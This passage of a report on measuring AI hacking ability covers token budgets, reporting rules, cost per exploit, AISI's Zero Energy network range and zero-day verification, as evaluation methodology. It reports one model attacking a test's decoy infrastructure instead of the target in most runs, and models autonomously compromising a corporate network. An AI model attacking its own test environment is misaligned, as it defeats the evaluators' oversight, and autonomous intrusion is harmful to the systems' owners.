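AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that success rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

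A low token limit mostly cuts off long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that a task taking a person ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The limit therefore has a large effect on time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 percent chance of success on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, the figure was about 14 hours. The estimated trend among models from the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit, so the choice of limit can affect how fast AI appears to be improving.

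Tokens are an imperfect unit of computation because a larger model does more work to produce each one. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead, counting a round of thinking and one tool call as one turn. They rejected a dollar limit because prices differ widely between companies, and a time limit because some services are slower. But the models' output per turn varied about threefold, so equal turns didn't mean equal computation. Recording turns, tokens and dollars together takes very little effort and lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

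For an attacker, the most practical figure may be the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at a task:

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $98 | 2 | $49 |
| $20 | $250 | 10 | $25 |
| $80 | $790 | 12 | $66 |

A very low limit stops attempts that were about to succeed, while a very high one spends money on many that never will. AISI and Irregular found this U-shaped pattern on their difficult tasks. In this example, the $80 limit produces two successes that the other limits miss, so the cheapest budget doesn't reveal the most ability.

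High token limits needn't be very expensive. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

### The Last Ones at 10 and 100 million tokens

AISI has run The Last Ones with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens. It reports averages over single attempts and found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew. According to AISI, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no full completions. The original Mythos Preview's three successes came with the 100 million limit, and AISI later reported six successes in ten attempts for the newer version.

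This also shows why the total number of tokens isn't enough to describe a test. With 100 million tokens, a tester could give the original Mythos Preview one attempt with about a 30 percent chance of success. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have essentially no chance, because every attempt would end too early. If p was measured on longer attempts than the tester plans to run, the pass@k formula can give too high a chance of success.

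McFadyen and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on Terminal-Bench, the general test of command-line agents. Splitting a token budget among ten attempts beat a single long attempt only when the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. At 10 million, the ten short attempts solved 72.0 percent of tasks at least once, against 65.7 percent for one long attempt. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a split budget than with one long attempt.

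For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to the 10 million mark but only 5 beyond it, so a sudden rise or fall in their curves at that point could come from the smaller sample. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had 10 runs all the way to 100 million.

### One success rate under several reporting rules

Evaluators count repeated attempts in different ways. Epoch AI collected the rules behind many published scores, and Cheng and colleagues describe the rule for SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of whether AI models can steal from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The last column shows the score each rule would produce for a model with a 5 percent chance of solving any given task on each attempt, assuming the attempts are independent.

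| Test | Reporting rule | How 5% would appear |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF tasks | Average over single attempts | 5% |
| ExploitGym | One attempt | 5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited | Best of 3 | 14% |
| SCONE-bench | Best of 8 | 34% |
| OpenAI's CTF tasks | pass@12 | 46% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 56% |

OpenAI isn't consistent across its own tests. It reports CVE-Bench as an average over single attempts, but for CTF tasks it runs 16 attempts and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). It's unclear how that set is chosen. With the usual estimator, one success in 16 attempts would earn 75 percent for that task, and two would earn 95 percent. But if OpenAI picks the 12 attempts with the best results, a single success among the 16 earns full credit, which makes the score pass@16.

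Pass@16 is a reasonable measure of whether a patient attacker could eventually succeed, while an average over single attempts measures how often the model succeeds. This difference makes it hard to compare an OpenAI score with an AISI score. Readers can't convert one into the other from the overall percentages, because the conversion depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. They could if evaluators published the number of attempts and successes for each task.

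### What the ExploitBench lead cost

In May 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had scored 9.90 out of 16 on ExploitBench for about $36,400, while GPT-5.5 had scored 5.51 for about $3,100. Mythos Preview scored 1.8 times as high but cost about 12 times as much. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI could close the gap with more compute.

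Lee and Brumley list the same figures on ExploitBench's leaderboard, but the two models didn't use the same scaffold. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and Mythos Preview ran in ExploitBench's standard scaffold. Both received automatic reminders to submit their progress, start wrapping up or keep working. (The Decoder describes these as human hints, but no human was involved.)

| Model and scaffold | Reminders | Average score out of 16 | Total cost |
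|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, standard | Yes | 9.90 | $36,428 |
| Mythos Preview, standard | No | 9.55 | $25,083 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Yes | 5.51 | $3,075 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | No | 4.30 | $1,255 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | Yes | 4.44 | $8,224 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | No | 3.76 | $6,322 |

When both models ran in the same scaffold, Mythos Preview cost only about four times as much as GPT-5.5, and its lead was larger. Much of the twelvefold cost difference therefore comes from Codex, which made GPT-5.5 cheaper and improved its performance.

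The costs are also rough. The Mythos Preview costs are estimates based on Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organizations access to the model. Lee and Brumley found that sending requests directly to the model companies, instead of through an intermediary, halved the cost of a run without changing the scores. The saving came from caching, which lowers the price of text the model has already processed.

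Spending as much on GPT-5.5 as on Mythos Preview would have paid for more runs. These wouldn't raise its average score, except by luck, but they could help it catch up in the number of flaws exploited at least once. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them, but 21 across both sets of runs.

For $36,428, GPT-5.5 in Codex could have made about 35 runs per flaw instead of 3. With reminders, it reached arbitrary code execution on 2 flaws and failed in all 117 runs on the other 39. If it had a 1 percent chance of success per run on each of those 39, all 117 runs would still fail about 31 percent of the time, so the results don't rule out that rate. At that rate, with 35 runs per flaw, it would exploit about 12 more, for a total of 14, close to Mythos Preview's 16 with reminders.

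That is probably too optimistic. Even in its best setup, GPT-5.5 escaped V8's sandbox on only 10 of the 41 flaws, so on most of the others it was several steps short of code execution. Longer runs also seem unlikely to help much, because Lee and Brumley found that the public models' failures in the standard scaffold were spread across the turn budget instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. More compute might have narrowed the gap, but the evidence points to a real difference in skill.

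On one flaw that both models could exploit, GPT-5.5 cost less per success than Mythos Preview. In Codex without reminders, GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of three runs at an average of $14 per run, or about $42 per success. Mythos Preview succeeded in every run, at an average of $72. A stronger model can cost more per success on an easy target, even if it is the only one that can exploit a hard target.

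### GPT-6 Astra's higher scores with fewer tokens

GPT-6 Astra is an easier case to interpret because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the new V8 flaws with far fewer output tokens. It did the same on ExploitGym, where OpenAI reports success rates of 42.4 percent for Astra and 30.3 percent for Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that Astra's successful runs would be substantially cheaper than Sol's if both models' tokens cost the same.

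A run with fewer output tokens isn't necessarily cheaper, because the agent also has to read its instructions, files and earlier steps, which are billed as input. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an agent reads 20 tokens for every one it writes, input makes up 80 percent of the bill before any discount for caching.

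Irregular's comparison covers only successful runs and leaves out the cost of failed ones. A model could cost little when it succeeds but still waste a lot of money on tasks it never solves. Astra also succeeded more often, so its cost per success probably fell even with failures included, but confirming that would require the total spending on both models and their actual prices.

### When a test hides ability

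Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to show a model's full ability, as in the earlier examples of tight budgets and agents that gave up early. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million.

How failed attempts end can help identify the problem. If most failures happen when the tokens run out, as with the rewritten CTF tasks described earlier, the budget is a likely cause. If the agent stops early or keeps repeating itself, a larger budget may not help, but a different prompt or scaffold could.

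No single setup is best for every model. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that reminders raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built working tools inside V8's sandbox from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8 with reminders, partly because failures of the model's service ended about three times as many runs early. A tester who used the same setup for both models would therefore underestimate one of them. Reporting each model's best result avoids this, as long as every model is tested with a similar number of setups, since each extra setup gives a model another chance at a lucky score.

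Scaffolds have sometimes mattered even more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by almost 40 percent over the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap later narrowed. AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

Refusals can also lower a score. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra's published results on the new V8 flaws came from a special access program for defenders, so the ordinary version might score much lower. A refusal should count as a failure if the tester wants to know what an ordinary user can get from the model. If the tester wants to know what the model is able to do, a refusal is closer to a missing result, and the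 tester needs a version with fewer safeguards.

### Which budget matters for risk

Evaluators should give models equal budgets when comparing their skill, but when assessing risk, it is more useful to ask what different attackers could afford.

Mythos Preview's ExploitBench runs were expensive compared with GPT-5.5's, but not compared with the value of what they produced. Without reminders, it exploited 18 flaws for $25,083, or about $1,400 each, including the cost of all the failures. Lee and Brumley note that Google offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. A government or a well-funded criminal group would hardly be put off by $1,400. For someone with $50 to spend, the price makes a real difference, though GPT-5.5 could exploit one of the flaws for about that much. (All of these runs started with the patch, and the cost excludes the work of turning an exploit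 into a usable attack.)

Time, as well as money, can limit an attacker. One who must finish before a software update may not have a week for one long attempt, but could run a hundred shorter ones at the same time. This works only if each attempt is long enough to succeed, which on The Last Ones meant at least 30 million tokens.

Token prices tend to fall, and AISI warns that abilities too expensive for most people today may become widely affordable. If prices halved every year, an exploit that costs $1,400 now would cost $175 in three years, even if the models didn't improve. A test with a very large budget can therefore give early warning of what ordinary attackers will be able to do later.

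Testers have limited budgets, so AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra compute stops increasing the number of tasks a model can solve. If extra compute is still increasing that number when the budget runs out, the tester can report the score only as a lower bound.

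## Targets with no planted solution

A model can recall a solution only if someone has already found one, so testers can rule out recall by choosing targets with no known solution. Extra compute can still help, as it can on any target. Some testers point agents at current software, where success may require a zero-day, a flaw that the maintainers don't know about. Others build a network and deliberately leave no way in.

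### What a success rules out

Suppose an agent finds a zero-day in the latest release of a database program and uses it to run code on the server. If nobody had published a write-up, a patch or an exploit for that flaw, the agent can't have memorized one in training or looked one up during the test. This argument doesn't depend on an accurate knowledge cutoff for the model, unlike a comparison of old and new tasks. Overfitting is also unlikely, because tricks that only work in CTF tasks don't help against ordinary software.

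The agent may still have had a lot of help, such as thousands of runs or an expert telling it which file to read. *BountyBench* (2025) suggests a way to measure how much such hints help. It uses 40 flaws that earned their finders a reward, and varies what the agent is told at the start, from nothing (as in a search for a zero-day) to the specific flaw. If one hint greatly improves a model's success rate, a zero-day that the model found with an expert's guidance is weak evidence of what it could do alone.

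Selective reporting is a bigger problem here than with a fixed benchmark, because outsiders don't know how many programs the model searched. A company that announces three zero-days could have searched 5 programs or 500.

A new flaw can also be closely related to an old one. In the CyberGym experiments, agents found 35 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches for earlier flaws. A model that remembers the report of an earlier flaw has a good idea of where to look for what the patch missed. An attacker could still exploit the remaining flaw, but finding it is weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar code.

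An agent may also attack the test's infrastructure instead of the target. OpenAI checked for this by placing decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. So testers have to read the transcripts even when there is no answer to leak.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model can't break into a network, the network may have no usable weakness. Once another model gets in, testers know a way in exists, and the first model's failure becomes informative.

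### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI's hardest cyber range is a whole company network, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (published December 1, 2026) describes as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The Last Ones, by contrast, had weak defenses and a planted route.

According to the technical report, as cited by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built the range, called Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The designers also worked out likely attacks in advance and planned defenses against them (threat modeling). Designing, building and securing the network took five months, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

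The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows accounts and computers form three separate groups for corporate, management and research systems. The defenses include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no internet access and no login for the company's systems. The agent's goal was to gain control of the research group's Windows systems by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. AISI gave the agents no further guidance.

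AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. The model solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
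| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per solve | $168 | $429 | – |

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage led with those figures, but the median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to the claim that the model did in five hours what took humans five months, because the humans spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

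Contamination, leakage and overfitting are poor explanations for these results. No write-up of Zero Energy existed, the agents were offline, and AISI had never used the range before, so OpenAI couldn't have tuned a model to it. AISI also reports that the agents had no human help.

Compute remains a partial explanation for the gap between the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

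It's harder to rule out variants of known attacks, because the public literature on breaking into Windows networks is large. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. This suggests the models did more than replay a familiar attack.

The machines were also missing security updates from September 2026 onwards, so some of their flaws could have been public by the time of the test. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably didn't include those flaws, since its knowledge cutoff was in April. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra's did depends on when its training data ended.

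### How much 12 successes prove

If a model has a probability p of solving the range in each run, it will succeed 12 times in a row with probability p¹². To find the lowest plausible value of p, a tester can ask which value would produce 12 straight successes only 5 percent of the time:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of solving Zero Energy is therefore above about 78 percent, with one-sided 95 percent confidence. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give a bound of about 76 percent. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower that to about 66 percent, but leaving the run out seems fair if the fault was unrelated to the attack's progress.

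The 78 percent applies only to Zero Energy as AISI tested it. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so one route that worked every time could have produced this result. AISI would learn almost nothing about the model's chances against a different network from even a thousand more successes on this one. If AISI had drawn 12 networks at random from a larger group, and the model had broken into each once, the same calculation would apply to the whole group.

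### The unintended foothold and other caveats

A misconfigured router made the attack easier than AISI had planned. It let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The models still had no login, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network.

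Mistakes like this are hard to classify in a test with no intended solution. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and the range was meant to test whether models could find a way in that nobody had planned. But the mistake left AISI with much less evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving around once inside. The next version of the range will test those two starting points separately. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake can't fully explain the other models' success.

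AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get from the public version.

The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder and responding. Such defenders could make a large difference in a real attack. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, with average scores of 51 and 52 percent, although Astra did better in the other areas Irregular tested.

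AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a standard Windows defense that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate, so it isn't obvious whether a larger one would be harder.

Other limits suggest the models could do more than the test showed. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

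### FrontierCyber

A suite with many unsolved targets can show how far an ability extends beyond one network. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes such a suite, built from real phones, routers, databases, networks and software. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, but does not prescribe a route. To succeed fully, the agent has to produce evidence that it achieved the goal, such as a hidden value that appears only afterward. Automated checks and human experts then examine the route it took.

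Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. A phone's browser has no legitimate way to detect which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a way around the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal.

Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be from factors such as how closely researchers have studied the code, how strong the defenses are, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then groups the challenges into four difficulty levels. The table shows Irregular's reported success rates for the two OpenAI models, with overall rates calculated from their 34 and 86 solved challenges.

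| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra has a clear lead overall, but the difficulty levels don't look very reliable. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular says that individual predictions can be wrong, and it revises its estimates after seeing what models solve. Astra's 39 percent on Hard challenges is therefore weak evidence that it can handle targets that human experts would find hard.

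The zeros at the Elite level are also ambiguous, because some Elite challenges may have no solution and a model could have solved none of the others by chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals fit only if fewer than 30 of the 226 challenges were Elite. If there were 20, a model with a 10 percent chance of solving each would still solve none about 12 percent of the time.

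Astra's 86 solutions aren't all zero-days either. FrontierCyber includes some old software versions with known flaws, where the agent only has to work out how to exploit them. Irregular labels those challenges separately, but its results for Astra don't show how many of them are among the 86.

Irregular does describe three of Astra's zero-days in general terms:

- In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a memory flaw and exploited it to run code with the same privileges as the database server.
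- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, it found a flaw that let it run code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it.
- On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app that was only allowed to read text messages to change or delete them.

Real software keeps changing, and a zero-day becomes a known flaw once somebody publishes it. Irregular therefore records dated versions of the suite, called snapshots, and considers two models' results comparable only if they come from the same snapshot and the same time. It reports that Astra and Sol ran on the same snapshot, but not when each ran.

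ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) describes a much smaller test of the same type. Each batch contains the current versions of six or seven important internet programs, none with a known exploit that lets an attacker run code remotely. One success would be serious news, but a model that failed on all of them might still be able to break into plenty of other software.

### Astra's zero-days in OpenAI's tests

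Astra also found two zero-days during OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, a test that wasn't designed to look for them, and used them as part of an attack. It scored 39.0 percent on the test. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it was disclosing the flaws to the maintainers.

Astra used the flaws successfully, which is good evidence that they were real. No published exploit for them could have been in its training data. But OpenAI wasn't measuring how often Astra could discover flaws, so the two finds can't be used to calculate a success rate.

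OpenAI also had experts lead tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. When the browser opened an HTML file, Astra's attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results seem to conflict with Irregular's conclusion that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two organizations may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened". OpenAI's experts may also have helped the model. OpenAI doesn't say how much they guided it or how many attempts failed.

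The experts' role matters because OpenAI used these tests to support its conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

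The browser and operating-system results are incomplete evidence for the first condition, since they cover two targets and involved an unknown amount of human guidance. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition. The agents had only a goal and no human help, and AISI believes its results support OpenAI's rating. Skeptics could still argue that a network that no one monitors isn't a hardened target.

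### How to check a discovery

Before counting a zero-day as evidence of skill, testers should reproduce it on a clean copy of the software in its usual configuration. A flaw may work only because the test environment had a protection switched off, as with Irregular's browser. Irregular's database flaw is more convincing in this respect because it worked on several release lines, including the latest version.

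The maintainers should then confirm the flaw, since they know how the program is supposed to behave. In December 2025, Irregular reported that its testing system had found three zero-days in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS, all since disclosed and patched. A patch is good evidence that the maintainers accepted the report. Until one is ready, testers usually have to keep the details secret, so outsiders can't check the discovery. In the meantime, testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their report so they can later prove they had written it by that date.

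Testers also need to search for earlier reports of the flaw in vulnerability databases, bug trackers and the program's recent code changes. Only the maintainers can check reports they received privately. A flaw that had already been reported privately wasn't a zero-day, but the model still found it without seeing the answer. If the earlier report was public, testers need to check whether the model could have seen it in training or during the test. They should also look for reports of similar flaws with the same root cause, since the model may have adapted one.

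Severity needs a separate review. The rewards for the flaws in *BountyBench* ranged from $10 to $30,485, so two models that each found five flaws could have achieved very different results. A flaw's severity also depends on what the attacker needs to begin with. Exploiting Astra's text-message flaw requires an app that the user has already allowed to read messages, while exploiting its database flaw requires only network access to a vulnerable server. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which model found each flaw.

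Finally, testers should report every attempt and every false alarm. Suppose a company spends $20,000 running a model on 200 programs:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs searched | 200 |
| Flaws the model reported | 50 |
| Flaws that testers reproduced | 30 |
| Flaws that maintainers confirmed | 24 |
| Confirmed flaws with no earlier report | 18 |
| New flaws of high severity | 4 |

The company could truthfully announce 18 zero-days. But maintainers rejected or never received 26 of the model's 50 reports, and each serious new flaw cost $5,000. If each report took two hours to check, people also spent 100 hours checking them. Figures like these would make large vulnerability counts, such as those from Project Glasswing, much easier to interpret.

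The company should choose the programs and the budget before it starts, and its results should count the programs in which the model found nothing. Otherwise it could omit 150 unsuccessful searches from a total of 200 and make the model's success rate look four times as high.

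## How many tasks and which comparisons are needed

Once a tester has reported every attempt, readers can work out how much of a result could be luck. Luck could often explain a lot of it, because most hacking benchmarks have few tasks.

### Why the task is the unit of evidence

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks. It solves the same 10 tasks every time and never solves the others. Its score is 50%, with a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) of 11 points, because another set of 20 tasks could easily have included 7 or 13 that it could solve. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce this error. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 3.5 points.

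Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation. With n tasks and K runs of each,

standard error = √((V_tasks + V_runs ÷ K) ÷ n)

V_tasks is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_runs is how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task reduces only the error from V_runs, while adding tasks reduces the error from both.

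Running each task several times shows how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance differences between runs. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which involved finding and repairing flaws that the researchers had inserted into real software. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded all four times on 132 tasks, failed all four times on 52, and had mixed results on 66. These counts imply that differences between tasks make up about 60 to 70 percent of the variance in its results. Even unlimited reruns would therefore cut its standard error by only about a fifth compared with one attempt per task.

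The balance between variation across runs and variation across tasks may differ on other tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when comparing two language models on the same test, variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty than variation between tasks. A tester should therefore run each task at least a few times to measure both before deciding whether to spend the rest of the budget on more runs or more tasks.

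The right unit of evidence also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar tasks. For a claim about benchmark accuracy alone, each run can count as one unit, as with AISI's 12 runs on the Zero Energy network.

Tasks can also resemble each other, which makes a test effectively smaller. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that treating the questions as independent made the standard error three times too small. Cybench's 40 tasks come from four competitions, and tasks by the same organizers may favor the same models. If each competition had supplied 10 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between the results on any two of them, the 40 tasks would be worth only

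40 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 14 independent ones

AISI has built a statistical framework, HiBayES, that models these layers (runs within tasks, and tasks within subject areas) together.

### A 25-point gap that might be zero

Now suppose a model solves 24 of 40 old tasks (60 percent) and 7 of 20 tasks newer than its knowledge cutoff (35 percent), with one attempt at each. The gap between old and new is 25 points, which sounds like strong evidence of contamination. Its standard error is

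√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 20) ≈ 13 points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 51 points. The data are consistent with a model that remembered nothing and with one that owes most of its old score to memory. Reporting "no significant contamination" would misread this result as badly as reporting a 25-point effect.

About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 20 new tasks, so those are the ones to add. Doubling them to 40 would narrow the interval to between 4 and 46, if the percentages stayed the same. Adding an unlimited number of old tasks instead would narrow it by about as much.

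The tester has to decide in advance how small a gap the test should detect. The table shows how many tasks each set needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming the model solves 60 percent of the old tasks.

| True gap | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 59 | 59 |
| 15 points | 171 | 171 |
| 10 points | 385 | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,531 | 1,531 |

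With 40 old and 20 new tasks, the chance of detecting a true 25-point gap is slightly under half. Measuring the gap to within 10 points would take about 180 tasks in each set.

A tester might find 59 new tasks by combining several live competitions, but could not find 385 new browser flaws with known exploits. New tasks can therefore reveal only large amounts of contamination in tests of exploit-building.

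These figures are also optimistic. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the 13 points above were 40 percent too small, the true figure would be 22.

CWE-bench shows how large a gap between public and private scores can appear by chance. Its researchers released 100 tasks along with the results and kept 150 private, so developers had presumably not trained on the public ones. Hy4 Preview scored 52.0 percent on the public tasks and 44.2 percent on the private ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 41.5 and 47.8. These gaps are only a little larger than the standard error of about 6 points. But the two models' gaps differ by 14 points, which someone could mistake for evidence of overfitting. With 11 agents there are 55 such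 pairs to choose from, so testers should name the comparison they care about before they see the scores.

### Testing two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved 182, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −1 to 14 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

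But the agents got the same overall result on 200 of the tasks, which say nothing about which is better. Opus 5.5 solved 33 that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. For b tasks that only the first model solved and c that only the second solved,

standard error = √(((b + c) ÷ n − ((b − c) ÷ n)²) ÷ n)

This gives 2.8 points, and the interval shrinks to between 1 and 12. Opus 5.5's lead is probably real.

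Wang calculates how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models scoring near 50 percent are tested on separate sets of problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Testing both models on the same problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing can't be used directly on one model's old and new scores, because the tasks are different, but it helps when a second model attempts both sets. Suppose the second model solves 16 of the 40 old tasks and 6 of the 20 new ones, so its score falls by 10 points while the first model's falls by 25. Without pairing, the interval for the 15-point difference between those falls runs from −21 to 51. Pairing narrows it a lot if the two models mostly solve the same tasks. For example, if 10 old tasks and 2 new ones are solved only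 by the first model, and 2 old tasks and 1 new one only by the second, the interval runs from −8 to 38.

That still includes zero, but getting the same precision without pairing would take about 2.4 times as many tasks. Anyone can do this calculation if the tester publishes the results for each task, but overall percentages aren't enough.

### Matching difficulty with item response models

No number of tasks will help if the new ones are simply harder. Item response models, which appeared earlier as a way to spot suspiciously high scores, can put old and new tasks on the same scale of difficulty. The version described by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gives the chance of success as

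p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

This formula adds the term a to the earlier formula for ability θ and difficulty δ. The value of a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and it was fixed at 1 in the earlier formula.

Average failure rates are a poor substitute for δ. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one question that only the small GPT-5 Nano can answer and another that only the full GPT-5 can. Both have the same failure rate, but the second is probably harder. Human ratings may not help much either. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty ratings that a science test's writers gave its questions and their difficulty for 22 language models.

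To use the formula, the tester runs a panel of other models on both sets and estimates the difficulty of every task. Suppose the panel's results show that the new tasks are 0.6 units harder than the old ones, and that tasks within each set are equally hard. The model in the example solved 35 percent of the new tasks, so with a equal to 1,

θ − δ(new) = ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ −0.62

θ − δ(old) = −0.62 + 0.60 = −0.02, which predicts a score of about 50 percent

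The model scored 60 percent on the old tasks. Difficulty therefore explains about 15 points of the 25-point gap, and the other 10 could easily be due to chance.

This correction can be badly wrong if the panel is contaminated too, because the old tasks will then look too easy. The estimated difference in difficulty might be 1.0 instead of 0.6. The predicted old score would then be 59 percent, and difficulty would seem to explain the whole gap. Balepur and colleagues found this kind of distortion in multiple-choice tests, where questions that appeared online had lower estimated difficulty and separated strong models from weak ones less well.

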